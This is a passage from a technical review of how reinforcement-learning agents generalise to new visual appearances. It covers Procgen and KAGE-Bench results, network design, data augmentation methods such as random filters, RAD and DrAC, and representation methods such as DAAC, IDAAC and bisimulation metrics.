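The evidence that three images are better than one is weaker than the last two rows suggest. Agents trained on three images had a smaller *loss*, but they succeeded less often on the new image than agents trained on one (78% against 85%). In some of the ten runs, the agent probably never learned the game, which would also explain the large spread between runs. When Cherepanov and colleagues repeated the comparison with a skeleton as the player, nearly all the agents learned. Success on a new image was then 89% after training on one image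 and 98% after training on three.

Averaged over each group, success fell by 53.3% for backgrounds, 80.5% for lighting effects and 86.8% for filters such as changes in hue or brightness. The background average combines five pairs in which agents trained on plain black, with losses of 92% to 99%, and five in which they trained on several colours or on images, with losses of zero to 19%. In every lighting and filter pair, the agents trained with no effect or filter, so the averages don't show that backgrounds are the mildest of the three. Varied lighting in training might have helped as much as varied backgrounds did.

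### What the losses in KAGE-Bench measure

For each agent, Cherepanov and colleagues separately took the best training score and the best test score reached at any point in training. They did this to find out whether good transfer was possible at all. But choosing a checkpoint by its test score overstates how well the agent transfers, so someone who used the final version might see larger losses in performance.

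A fixed policy that presses right and jump on every step, without using the image, succeeds 59% of the time. Agents trained on black did far worse than that on purple, so they would have done better by ignoring the image. The 65% success rate on three new colours is barely above 59%, but those agents were not just holding down two buttons. Their returns averaged about −340, while the fixed policy, which is penalised for every jump, averaged about −5,000.

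The success rate can also overstate how badly agents perform, because an agent that covers 480 units counts as a complete failure. When the researchers removed all colour from the image, the success rate fell from 100% to 2%, although the agents still travelled 87% as far as before.

None of the backgrounds was designed to predict reward. A scrolling image might have indicated progress, but plain black can't, and the agents trained on black lost the most performance. These results therefore show visual fragility rather than reliance on a reward cue, and a little variety in the training backgrounds removed much of it. Ko and Ok's Procgen agents likewise coped much better with new backgrounds after training on many.

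Adding more backgrounds could even make reliance more likely if each level always keeps the same one. If a generator had 128 equally likely backgrounds instead of 34, about 101 of them would appear in a set of 200 levels. By the same formula as before, they would explain about half of the variance in level length by chance, instead of 17%. Drawing a new background every time the agent replays a level would avoid this, because no layout would always appear with the same background.

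More variety also does not break a designed pairing by itself, as Xing and colleagues found when they gave each robot task its own additional camera positions. If an agent sees a hundred different desert scenes, all in long levels, it has good reason to ignore the differences between the scenes, but it can still use the desert theme they share as a cue for a long level.

### Network depth, width and design

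Song and colleagues' experiments come closest to testing whether the network itself can reduce reliance on misleading cues, because the nuisance part of the agent's observations predicts the right action during training.

In the many-step version of their linear control problem, Song and colleagues added more linear layers to the policy. Multiplying several matrices together gives another matrix, so the deeper policy can't represent anything that the original couldn't. The generalization gap still shrank, and so did the overall size of the policy's weights. Making the layers wider had a similar effect. Gradient descent apparently reaches a policy that generalizes better when there are more layers, out of the many that do equally well in training.

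It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from less reliance on misleading cues, because a deeper or wider network could also reduce the fragility that leftover random weights cause.

The results were more mixed in standard simulated control tasks with ten training levels. More layers helped networks with tanh activations balance a pole, and wider layers helped networks with ReLU activations control a simulated swimmer. Too many tanh layers made it hard to train a running cheetah at all. Residual connections improved generalization and made training more stable.

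To test image-based networks, Song and colleagues converted the state into 84×84 images. Half of each image was drawn the same way in every level, and the other half was drawn differently in each level. Nature-CNN did worst on new levels, IMPALA-CNN did better, and IMPALA-Large, a deeper version, did best. The three rank in the same order in CoinRun. Nature-CNN has about 600,000 parameters and IMPALA-CNN has 622,000, so size can hardly explain the difference between those two. In Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun table, IMPALA-CNN had no advantage over Nature-CNN with 100 training levels, but it led by 10 points with 500 and 17 with 4,000. The design seems to matter only when there are enough levels to learn something general from.

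Song and colleagues also trained well-known image-classification networks on 100 CoinRun levels. All reached the maximum training score of 10 except the two VGG networks and the Relational Memory Core, which reached 9. Scores on new levels varied widely.

| Score on new levels | Networks |
|---|---|
| 6.5 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
| 6.0 | Inception-v4, Shake-Shake |
| 5.5 | IMPALA-Large with batch normalisation, MobileNet-v1, MobileNet-v2, ResNet-50, ResNet-152 |
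| 5.0 | ResNet-101 |
| 4.5 | NASNet-Mobile |
| 4.0 | NASNet-CIFAR |
| 3.0 | AlexNet, CifarNet, VGG-A, VGG-16 |
| 2.5 | Relational Memory Core, which uses attention on raw pixels |

Parameter count does not predict this order well. The standard VGG-16 has about 30 times as many parameters as MobileNet-v1 but scored 2.5 points lower. Increasing the depth of ResNet from 50 layers to 152 made no difference. Residual connections are common near the top of the table, but Inception-v4 and MobileNet-v1 don't have them.

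To find out why some networks generalise better, Song and colleagues showed the policy only the level-specific half of the picture, so the agent could earn reward only by memorising each level's picture. In the linear control problem, Nature-CNN memorised 30 levels but not 50, and IMPALA-CNN memorised two but not five. IMPALA-Large, the largest of the three, failed even with two. It also memorised less than IMPALA-CNN on the swimming task.

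This is the best evidence that a network's design can make it less able to exploit level-specific scenery. But the pictures came from randomly weighted networks and don't resemble game art. IMPALA-CNN solved 99% of 100 CoinRun training levels but failed a third of new ones, so its limited memory in the artificial test didn't prevent overfitting in a real game.

### Larger networks in Procgen

Cobbe and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of channels in IMPALA-CNN, which multiplies the parameters by about four and sixteen, and scores on new Procgen levels clearly improved. Nature-CNN learned almost nothing. The larger networks also learned faster when every level was new, so part of their advantage comes from better learning in general rather than from resisting irrelevant cues.

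Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, gave the network several recent frames at once, using three-dimensional convolutions, whose filters extend over time as well as across the image. They trained it with VSOP, a relative of PPO that explores more deliberately. With 16 frames and twice as many channels, the average gap to a perfect score on new levels fell from 0.58 to 0.36. They did not test the extra frames and the extra channels separately.

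The same change from one frame to eight, with three-dimensional convolutions, did not help PPO and made it worse in some games. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO doesn't gather enough new information to make use of a more complex network, and that larger models are more prone to memorising repeated data. If so, a larger network trained on the same 200 levels could become more reliant on their scenery. However, they compared scores only on new levels, so their results don't show whether the PPO agents memorised more.

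IMPALA-CNN flattens its final feature maps into one long list, so the next layer has separate weights for every position on the screen. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) replaced each map with its average. The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on new Procgen levels than the largest IMPALA-CNN, with 35% fewer parameters. Shifting the characters across a fixed background also changed its actions less than IMPALA-CNN's. The gains were largest in games where the view isn't centred on the player.

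Averaging a feature over the frame discards where it appears but keeps how much of it there is. This should make it harder for the network to recognise a level from the position of two ledges, but not much harder to recognise one from a blue sky, which fills much of the frame and raises the average of any feature that responds to blue. The higher scores are therefore weak evidence that the network relies less on themes.

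Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues followed up with *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (2026), for which they redrew Procgen at resolutions from 48×48 to 112×112 pixels without showing any more of the level. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 games. With average pooling and the widest network, the gap between training and new levels narrowed from about 0.3 at the lowest resolution to 0.23 at the highest, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score. With the flattened network, a large gap remained at every resolution. Gains were largest in games with small or distant objects, such as Dodgeball and StarPilot. An agent would plausibly depend less on scenery when it can see the objects that matter, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek had already found that shrinking the image often erased the goal in Maze.

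Direct evidence about backgrounds comes only from StarPilot. Trumpp and colleagues marked the pixels to which the policy was most sensitive. As resolution rose from 64×64 to 112×112, the unmarked share of the image grew from about 72% to 82% for the network with average pooling. The pixels still marked were mainly those showing the player, nearby enemies and projectiles. The equivalent maps for the value function covered much of the scene, including the background, at every resolution. Trumpp and colleagues consider this natural because value depends on the whole situation, but the value estimates could also be relying on the background in the way Raileanu and Fergus warn about. Repainting the background in the high-resolution game would show whether they are.

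Scale did not prevent reliance on the background in the robot experiments of Gerigk and colleagues. The models that followed it were far larger than any of these game-playing networks and had already trained on large collections of images and text.

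## How well does altering the training images work?

Data augmentation trains an agent on altered copies of its observations, for example with new colours or with part of the image covered. If the same desert level appears sometimes in blue and sometimes in orange, with the same length and reward, colour stops predicting reward. For this to work, the alteration has to hide the nuisance feature well enough that the agent can't infer the original, while preserving whatever the agent needs to play.

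Mild alterations often don't hide enough of the cue. Suppose desert backgrounds go with long levels and have a brightness of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, while forest backgrounds go with short levels and have a brightness of 0.6. Multiplying the brightness by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 spreads the deserts over the range 0.15 to 0.45 and the forests over 0.3 to 0.9. An agent that treats anything above 0.45 as a forest will still classify every desert and three quarters of the forests correctly. If the two are equally common, it will be right on 87.5% of levels.

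In terms of mutual information, if C is the original background, C′ the altered one and R the return, then

I(C′; R) ≤ I(C; R).

The left side falls to zero if altered deserts and altered forests have the same range of appearances, and doesn't fall at all if the agent can always tell them apart. Recolouring alone is unlikely to make them indistinguishable, because a recoloured forest still has the outlines of trees.

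### Random filters

Lee and colleagues (2019) proposed passing each image through a small filter with random weights. Each number in the output is a weighted sum of the 27 numbers in a 3×3 patch of the red, green and blue grids. The method draws new weights at each training iteration, so colours and fine textures keep changing while larger shapes stay in place. It leaves the images unaltered with a probability of 0.1, because training only on filtered images can be difficult. It also filters the images the agent receives while collecting experience.

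A second term in the loss encourages the network to produce the same features with and without the filter:

L = L_policy(f(s)) + β · ‖h(f(s)) − h(s)‖²

Here f is the random filter, h(s) is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, and β is 0.002. At test time, the agent averages its action probabilities over ten random filters.

On the single CoinRun level, combining the filters with the feature-matching term raised the success rate on unseen backgrounds from 34.6% to 78.1%. The filters alone reached 76.7%, so the feature-matching term added little. Colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast and saturation, reached 43.1%, and covering random patches with coloured boxes reached 41.9%. The training background never changed, so these figures mainly measure how easily a change in appearance disrupts the agent.

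In a larger test, Lee and colleagues trained agents on 500 levels drawn with half of CoinRun's visual themes, then tested them on 1,000 new levels drawn with the other half. Agents trained with coloured boxes succeeded in 39.8% of the new levels, and agents trained with random filters succeeded in 58.7%. The new levels also had new layouts, so the change in appearance doesn't explain all of the remaining failures. The test also provides little evidence about chance correlations with reward, because with 17 backgrounds in 500 levels, background would account by chance for only about 3% of the variance in level length.

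Random filters also did better than a modest number of real themes. In DeepMind Lab, PPO scored 55.4 on unfamiliar walls and floors after training with one theme, 218.3 after training with 16, and 358.2 after training with one theme and random filters. A robot that had to lift a block scored higher on unfamiliar tables and blocks after training in one filtered scene (356.8) than in 25 unfiltered ones (168.8).

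### A test with a misleading cue

The experiment with bright dogs and dark cats comes closest in this work to testing whether an alteration removes a misleading cue, because brightness was correlated with the label in training. The table shows accuracy on the training pictures and on the reversed test set of dark dogs and bright cats.

| Alteration in training | Training pictures | Reversed pictures |
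|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 40.3% |
| Coloured boxes | 95.9% | 41.2% |
| Colour jitter | 95.2% | 43.5% |
| Inverting light and dark half the time | 91.0% | 47.1% |
| Greyscale | 96.4% | 70.9% |
| Random filters | 95.9% | 84.4% |

Colour jitter hardly helped, as expected from the calculation with deserts and forests. More surprisingly, converting the images to greyscale by averaging the three colour grids raised accuracy on the reversed pictures by 30 points, even though averaging preserves brightness. The network trained on unaltered images was therefore probably using the colour of the fur as much as its brightness.

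Inversion should break the link between brightness and label, since it makes half of the bright dogs dark. But a network may recognise an inverted photograph by its odd colours and then interpret the brightness in reverse. The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points. A random filter can change colours in so many ways that its effects would be much harder for a network to undo.

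Lee and colleagues quote 90.3% accuracy for an earlier method that used brightness labels and a network pretrained on a large set of photographs. Random filters came close without the labels or the pretraining. But sorting photographs is much simpler than playing a game, and no one has repeated the test with a visual theme that correlates with level length.

### Colours that the agent needs

A random filter alters useful colours as well as misleading ones. Lee and colleagues expect their method to fail when the agent must collect some objects and avoid others of the same shape but a different colour. They tested a milder case, a CoinRun level with gold coins to collect and silver ones to avoid. The agent learned the task, but the layout was fixed, so it could tell the coins apart by position.

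They also argue that colour-matching tasks should still work. If a red key opens a red door, the filter changes both in the same way and they still match. But in Heist, a Procgen game with coloured keys and locks, Ko and Ok trained agents on 200 levels with one background and found that random filters with feature matching lowered the score on those same levels from 9.0 to 7.7. The loss may have come from the colour changes or from the general difficulty of learning from altered images.

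Ko and Ok also found a much smaller benefit on new backgrounds, where the method raised the average score across seven Procgen games by 8%. In CoinRun, the score rose from 5.48 to 5.65. Their agents trained on 200 layouts for 25 million steps, whereas the agents that went from 34.6% to 78.1% had trained on one layout for 100 million. It isn't clear whether these differences explain the disagreement.

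Random filters may also fail to disguise black backgrounds. A filter that adds no constant leaves pure black areas black, because a weighted sum of zeros is zero. In the pair of Ninja levels that Raileanu and Fergus described, one background was black and the other blue. If the black was pure, an agent could still tell the two levels apart through any such filter.

### Crops, patches and colour jitter

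Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* that altering training images could help an agent without any change to the learning algorithm. Their method, RAD, alters the images in each training batch before they reach the network. They tried ten alterations, including random crops, greyscale, rotation, coloured boxes and colour jitter. Agents often receive several successive frames at once so that they can judge speed, and RAD alters them all in the same way to preserve the motion.

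Crops helped most in the DeepMind Control Suite. After 500,000 steps, the walker scored 918 with RAD and 42 with the same algorithm on unaltered images. These tasks had a plain, unchanging background, so the improvement reflects faster learning rather than the removal of a misleading cue. Cropping can make an object's position on the screen a less reliable cue, but it doesn't change colours, such as the blue of a sky.

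Shifting the image can also do harm. In CoinRun the player is always at the centre of the image, so an agent can judge its distance from a pit from the pit's position alone. A common form of cropping in Procgen shifts the image by up to 12 of its 64 pixels in each direction, so the agent must also locate the player before it can time a jump. Ko and Ok did not use crops in games whose view follows the player because, they argued, a crop makes the player hard to find.

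Some versions of CoinRun, including the one Lee and colleagues used, also show the player's speed as the colour of two boxes in the top left corner. Cropping can remove these boxes, and a random filter changes which colour stands for each speed. The agents trained with random filters still reached 78.1%, so they evidently did not need a fixed colour code.

Coloured boxes can hide important objects. When Ko and Ok used them during training in BigFish, where the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones, the score on the training levels dropped from 13.9 to about 5 with RAD and to below 3 with two other methods. When they introduced the boxes only after training, the score was 11.2.

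### Consistency losses

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, identified a mathematical problem with feeding altered images to PPO. For each recorded action, PPO calculates the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Before the first update the two policies are the same, so the ratio should be 1. But if the old probability comes from the original image and the new one from an altered image, the ratio is

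π(a | f(s)) / π_old(a | s),

which can be any size. Suppose that an agent jumps with probability 0.3 on the original image and 0.9 on the altered one. The ratio is then 3 before the agent has learned anything. PPO normally stops reinforcing an action once the ratio passes 1.2, so it would ignore this jump even if it turned out well. Agents that play through the random filter avoid the problem, because both probabilities refer to the same altered image.

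The solution that Raileanu and colleagues proposed, DrAC, computes the PPO objective on the original images and uses the altered ones only in two extra terms:

G_π = KL[π(a | s) ‖ π(a | f(s))]

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s)))²

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The agent maximises J_PPO − α_r(G_π + G_V), so an alteration that changes its action probabilities or value estimate lowers this objective.

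The value term bears directly on the two Ninja levels, whose opening frames are worth about 9.76 with the black background and 9.51 with the blue one. Imagine an alteration that turns each background into the other. If v₁ and v₂ are the two predictions and w is the weight on consistency, training minimises

(v₁ − 9.76)² + (v₂ − 9.51)² + 2w(v₁ − v₂)².

The difference between the best predictions is then 0.25/(1 + 4w). With w = 0.1 it is about 0.18, so more than two thirds of the background's effect on value would remain. A consistency loss therefore weakens a reward cue but may not remove it, even when the alteration is ideal. A larger weight would weaken the cue further but could make the agent less responsive in general.

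DrAC can also choose the alteration automatically. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several slot machines with unknown payouts. At update t, it picks the alteration f with the highest value of

Q_t(f) + c · √(log t / N_t(f)),

where Q_t(f) is the average return after recent updates that used f, N_t(f) is the number of times it has used f, and c sets how readily it tries neglected options. It averages only recent returns because an alteration that helps a beginner may not help a competent player.

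However, the bandit chooses alterations based on the return on the training levels. If the agent earns reward there by relying on a background cue, hiding the cue may lower the return, and the bandit would then tend to avoid the alteration that removes this reliance.

On new levels across the 16 Procgen games, PPO trained on images changed with the best alteration for each game averaged 131% of plain PPO's score. With DrAC's consistency terms, the average was 138%. The policy term alone gave 127% and the value term alone 115%. Using a bandit to choose the alteration gave 140%, compared with 103% for choosing at random.

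DrAC with crops in every game reached 133%. Crops don't change the colour of a background, so most of the average improvement probably has little to do with colour cues.

### Mixed images and Q-learning

Mixreg, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, blends two observations and their training targets in the same proportions. In Raileanu and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 115% of PPO's score on new Procgen levels. Mixing encourages a network to change its predictions smoothly, but it doesn't break a link between background and value. An even blend of the two Ninja frames has a dark blue background and a target of about 9.64, which a network could fit perfectly by lowering its estimate as the background gets bluer.

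Strong alterations cause a different problem in Q-learning, where the agent learns from its own predictions. The target for an action's Q-value is

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next observation and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. If a random filter alters s′, the prediction for the same situation may be high one time and low the next. The noise enters the target, then the Q-values trained on it, and then the targets calculated from those. Taking the maximum makes matters worse, because it tends to select actions whose values happen to be too high.

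SODA and SVEA, both from 2021, avoid this in different ways. In SODA, Hansen and Wang train the policy and Q-values without the strong alterations. A separate task teaches the encoder to produce features of an altered image from which a small network can predict the features of the original. In SVEA, Hansen, Su and Wang calculate the target y from the unaltered next image, then train the Q-values of both the original and the altered current image towards it:

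L = α(Q(s, a) − y)² + β(Q(f(s), a) − y)²

This keeps the target stable but doesn't guarantee that it is free of the cue. If Q-values for unaltered images depend on the background, so does the target y. The DMControl Generalization Benchmark, the usual test of both methods, can't reveal this dependence because its training background never varies.

### Redrawing a level in another style

A generative model can change the whole look of a scene, not just its colours. *Bootstrap State Representation using Style Transfer for Better Generalization* (Rahman and Xue, 2022) presents a method of this kind called Thinker. Thinker first collects frames from an agent acting at random and converts each frame into 1,000 numbers with a network trained on photographs. A clustering algorithm then sorts the frames into three groups, each made up of frames that look alike.

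Thinker then trains a generator to redraw a frame from one group in the style of another. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real frames from redrawn ones and to identify their group, while the generator learns to fool it. To preserve the content, a further loss penalises the generator if redrawing a frame in another style and then back again does not recover the original:

L_rec = ‖x − G(G(x, c), c′)‖₁

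Here x is the frame, c′ its own group and c the new one. The agent learns from the redrawn frames.

In principle, this could break a pairing that the game's designer built in. If the groups matched the themes, the generator would produce long levels that look like forests and short levels that look like deserts. But the pairing could also lead the generator to change more than the theme. If every desert level has wide pits and every forest level has narrow ones, the discriminator can reject a forest with a wide pit as fake. Training then pushes the generator to narrow the pit, and the reconstruction loss won't prevent this as long as the pit can be widened again on the way back.

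Rahman and Xue tested Thinker on four Procgen games, Maze, CaveFlyer, Dodgeball and Jumper, with five runs each. Its median score on new levels was higher than those of PPO and RAD with coloured boxes in all four. Random crops failed badly in these games. Maze shows the whole board, so a crop may hide the goal or part of the route. Thinker did worse in Maze with ten groups than with three, perhaps because a generator trained on small groups starts to change details that matter. Rahman and Xue did not pair any style with reward.

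In ARPO, Rahman and Xue's follow-up method from *Adversarial Style Transfer for Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the generator also learns to change the agent's action probabilities as much as possible, while the agent learns to keep them the same. If a policy relies on the background, the generator should learn to alter the background, without anyone having to guess which feature is misleading. But removing an enemy would also change the agent's actions, and only the reconstruction loss discourages the generator from doing that.

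The results were poor. Across the 16 Procgen games, ARPO had the highest average score on new levels in five, compared with seven for plain PPO and four for RAD. In BossFight it scored 2.9 against PPO's 6.4. It did better than PPO on the walker task with distracting backgrounds or colours, but there were only three runs and their results differed widely. In some walker images, the generator blacked out parts of the background and left the robot's pose unchanged, which is roughly what it should do if the background misleads the agent.

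In *Style-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Ahn and Park apply a similar contest to the encoder's features instead of the image. Their generator changes the average and spread of each feature channel, which tend to reflect colour and texture. Across eight Procgen games, their agents had an average rank of 2.9, narrowly ahead of DrAC with the bandit at 3.1. With no distractions, however, their walker agent scored 325, while one trained with random crops scored 930. They suggest that the generator may learn unhelpful changes when the training images look alike.

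More recent work with generated images comes mainly from robotics. In 2025, Xing and colleagues used artificial camera views to help a robot arm perform its task. This is better evidence of cue removal than any of the Procgen results, because the training data actually paired the viewpoint with the task. The artificial views worked because the researchers knew which cue to remove.

### When to alter the images

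Learning a game and learning to ignore its appearance can interfere with each other. Ko and Ok separated the two. They proposed a distillation step, in which the network learns to reproduce the answers of a saved copy of itself. If π_old is the saved policy, π the new one and φ an alteration, the policy part of the loss is

KL[π_old(o) ‖ π(o)] + KL[π_old(o) ‖ π(φ(o))].

The first term preserves the agent's behaviour on original images, and the second trains it to behave the same way on altered ones. DrAC's consistency terms have no equivalent of the first term. A network that gave the same output for every image would satisfy them perfectly, so they can't safely replace the game's reward as a training signal.

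Ko and Ok applied this step either after every fifth round of PPO or only once, after 20 million steps of ordinary training. They trained all agents on 200 levels with a single background. The table gives average scores as a multiple of plain PPO's in the same setting. They tested the random filters in seven games and the crops in six, four of which were not among those seven, so rows can be compared only if they use the same alteration.

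| Alteration | Method | Training levels | New backgrounds | New levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random filter | RAD | 0.98 | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Random filter | DrAC | 0.88 | 1.86 | 0.84 |
| Random filter | Distillation during training | 0.88 | 1.92 | 0.70 |
| Random filter | Distillation afterwards | 0.98 | 2.11 | 0.87 |
| Crop | RAD | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Crop | DrAC | 1.08 | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Crop | Distillation during training | 1.25 | 0.94 | 1.80 |
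| Crop | Distillation afterwards | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.09 |

Random filters doubled scores on new backgrounds but lowered them on new levels. Crops raised scores on new levels but lowered them on new backgrounds. An alteration seems to help only with the kind of change it imitates, so a higher score on new levels is not evidence that an agent has stopped using the background.

Random filters worked best when applied after training, through distillation. This needed only half a million recorded frames and hardly affected the agent's play on its training levels. In Climber, it raised the score on new backgrounds from 1.97 to 8.11, not far below the 9.78 of agents trained directly on those backgrounds. Crops were more useful during training because they helped agents learn the game itself.

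The best time to alter the images also depends on the game. In Chaser, cropping the images improved learning from the start, but agents gradually lost the benefit if the cropping stopped early. In Heist, cropping slightly slowed learning, and using it only in the last fifth of training quickly raised scores on new levels. Ko and Ok contrast this with image classification, where altering the images early in training can be enough. In reinforcement learning, the data keep changing as the agent improves, which may be why it forgets what it learned from the altered images.

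One study added "no alteration" to the options of a DrAC-style bandit and followed it with distillation. The bandit mostly chose crops in Chaser and no alteration in Heist. After distillation, Heist agents scored 7.9 on new backgrounds and 5.7 on new levels, compared with 5.2 and 4.1 for PPO. Using random colours and crops together throughout training reduced DrAC's score on Chaser's training levels from 5.63 to 0.16.

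### Varied backgrounds and existing cues

Random filters helped less when the training levels already had varied backgrounds. In Climber, Jumper and Ninja, distillation during training multiplied scores on new backgrounds by 1.7 to 3.7 for agents that had seen only one background, but raised them by only 3% to 16% for agents trained with the usual variety. Colour jitter helped the second group somewhat more, raising scores by 20% on average. The two groups were tested on different backgrounds, but the results suggest that altering images reduces visual fragility mostly by making up for a lack of variety.

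Distillation after training can preserve an agent's reliance on misleading cues. Its first term trains the network to keep giving the same outputs for the original images, so an agent that has learned to act differently in desert levels because they are usually long will keep doing so. The second term even trains the network to give the desert output when the desert's colours have changed, which it can do if it recognises the level in some other way, such as by its outlines.

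An agent can't learn to associate particular backgrounds with reward if it trains with only one background that looks the same throughout. Ko and Ok trained a Heist agent this way and then used random filters to prepare it for other backgrounds. It scored 8.15 on a set of 15 backgrounds, while an agent trained directly on those 15 scored 6.53. Heist shows the whole maze at once, so the background doesn't scroll and can't indicate progress either.

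## Can the agent learn a representation that leaves appearance out?

Altering the training images works only if someone guesses which feature is misleading. Another approach changes what the encoder learns. Raileanu and Fergus stop the policy's encoder from learning to predict value, which removes one training signal that favours recognising a level by its background. Other methods train the encoder to give similar features to situations that lead to the same rewards or call for the same actions, however different they look.

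### Separate networks for policy and value

Replacing the shared encoder with separate networks for the policy and the value function fails on its own. Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) reports that agents with fully separate networks did far worse, even on their training levels, and made no visible progress in many games. The policy's own training signal is noisy and often close to zero, whereas value prediction normally supplies a steadier signal from which the encoder learns useful features.

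DAAC, the first of the two algorithms that Raileanu and Fergus developed, uses advantage prediction as the steadier signal. One network outputs the policy and an estimate of each action's advantage, and a second network outputs only the value. The first network maximises

J_DAAC = J_π + α_s · S_π − α_a · L_A, where L_A is the average of (A_θ(s_t, a_t) − Â_t)².

Here J_π is the PPO objective, S_π is a bonus for varied actions, A_θ is the predicted advantage and Â_t is its target. The weight α_a is 0.25 in Procgen. The value network minimises the average of (V_φ(s_t) − V̂_t)², where V̂_t is the discounted reward the agent collected from step t onwards.

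The advantage targets come from the value network:

Â_t = Σ_k (γλ)^(k−t) · δ_k, with δ_t = r_t + γV_φ(s_{t+1}) − V_φ(s_t).

The sum runs from step t to the end of the episode, and λ is 0.95. Each δ measures how much better a step turned out than the value network predicted. If the value network has memorised the lengths of the black and blue Ninja levels, γV(s_{t+1}) equals V(s_t) on a normal run, so δ is zero in both levels and the targets don't depend on the level's length. A value network that could not distinguish the levels would produce the errors in the advantages that Liu and colleagues described. DAAC therefore benefits from a value network that recognises levels, even by their backgrounds, as long as the policy's encoder doesn't learn from it directly.

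Because the policy and value networks were separate, Raileanu and Fergus could also train them at different rates. In Procgen, they made nine passes over each batch of data for the value network and one for the policy network.

Raileanu and Fergus compared DAAC with two variants, using five runs each. DVAC keeps the separate value network but trains the policy's encoder to predict value instead of advantage. AAC keeps PPO's single network and adds an advantage output to it. DAAC did better than both on most of the 16 Procgen games, with little difference in CaveFlyer and Maze. DVAC's weaker results suggest that DAAC's improvement doesn't come only from a more accurate value function or a different training schedule. AAC's results suggest that predicting advantages doesn't help much if value prediction still shapes the same encoder.

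Both results fit the theory that value prediction makes the policy rely on misleading cues. But DAAC also scored higher on the training levels, where such cues still work, so part of its lead must come from better learning in general.

Complete separation may not be necessary. In a comparison of four degrees of separation on Procgen, networks split near the input did not generalize as well as expected, while those split near the output were competitive.

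### Hiding the order of events

IDAAC adds a second safeguard to DAAC. An agent that knows how many steps remain in a partly visible level must have recognised the level, so Raileanu and Fergus try to remove that knowledge from the policy's features. They train a discriminator D, which receives the features f_i and f_j of two observations from the same episode and estimates the probability that the first one came earlier. If s_i did come before s_j, a suitable loss for the discriminator is

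L_D = −log D(f_i, f_j) − log[1 − D(f_j, f_i)].

The published formula has the pair in the same order in both terms. As written, that loss is lowest when the discriminator always outputs ½, so the reversed order above is presumably the intended one.

The encoder learns to make the discriminator uncertain, by minimising

L_E = −½ log D(f_i, f_j) − ½ log[1 − D(f_i, f_j)].

This loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when D is ½. If the discriminator assigns 90% probability to one order, the loss is about 1.20. The full objective is J_DAAC − α_i · L_E. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the encoder, with the other held fixed each time. The value network is not involved.

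This penalty discourages features that change as an episode goes on, such as the position of scrolling scenery. It does little about a backdrop that stays the same throughout a level. Both observations in a pair come from the same episode, so they have the same backdrop, and its colour doesn't help the discriminator order them. The encoder could therefore keep the difference between the black and blue Ninja levels without increasing the penalty. The penalty can also discourage useful features. In Heist, holding a key is a sign that the episode is further along, but the agent also needs that information to choose its actions.

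The discriminator made little difference in Procgen. Raileanu and Fergus gave it a weight of only 0.001, and it raised the average test score from 162% of PPO's to 164%, which is well within the variation between runs.

When backgrounds were redrawn, the features of DAAC and IDAAC changed less than those of PPO and PPG. In some cases, the features of PPO agents trained on 10,000 levels changed even less, so a large training set can achieve the same thing without a special algorithm. The test also used raw distances between feature vectors, so a network whose features are all small would look steady even if the background influenced it as much as anything else in the frame.

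DAAC and IDAAC outperformed the other methods on three control tasks with video backgrounds (balancing a pole, swinging a pole up and catching a ball in a cup), whether the videos were filmed or computer-generated. The settings differed considerably from those used in Procgen. The discriminator's weight was 0.1, a hundred times higher, and the value network was updated once for every 32 policy updates.

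Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that hiding the number of remaining steps won't help with every problem, and that they lack a firm theoretical argument for why predicting advantages improves generalization. They suggest that advantages may be harder to use for memorising a level's length, or may follow the underlying state more closely than values do.

### Grouping states by their rewards

Bisimulation is an older idea from computer science. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to bisimilar states. Nuisance features don't affect these rewards or probabilities, so two images of the same situation against different backgrounds are bisimilar.

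Exact equivalence is too strict for most uses, because the smallest difference in reward breaks it. The bisimulation metric replaces it with a distance:

d(s_i, s_j) = max_a [(1 − c) · |R(s_i, a) − R(s_j, a)| + c · W₁(P(·|s_i, a), P(·|s_j, a); d)].

R is the immediate reward, P is the distribution over next states, and c is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. W₁ is the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance, the smallest average distance, measured by d, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Because d appears in its own definition, computing it means starting from a guess and applying the formula repeatedly.

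The maximum over actions makes this impractical with images. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, replaced it with the action that the agent actually took. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), trains the encoder so that distances between feature vectors match distances in behaviour. For two observations with features z_i and z_j, the encoder's loss is

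(‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ · W₂(P̂(·|z_i, a_i), P̂(·|z_j, a_j)))².

A second network, P̂, predicts a normal distribution over the next features. W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance with a simple formula for normal distributions. At each training step, the program draws a batch of stored experiences, pairs it with a shuffled copy, and updates the policy, the encoder and the prediction network in turn. The policy learns by SAC, whose value loss also trains the encoder.

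Zhang and colleagues use two theoretical results to support this. If c is at least as large as the discount factor, then

|V*(s_i) − V*(s_j)| ≤ d(s_i, s_j) / (1 − c),

where V* is the value under the best policy and d is the distance under that policy. States that are close together therefore have similar values. And if an encoder merges states within a distance ε of each other, the best achievable value changes by at most 2ε/((1 − γ)(1 − c)). That guarantee is loose. With γ and c both at 0.99, it allows an error of 20,000 times ε.

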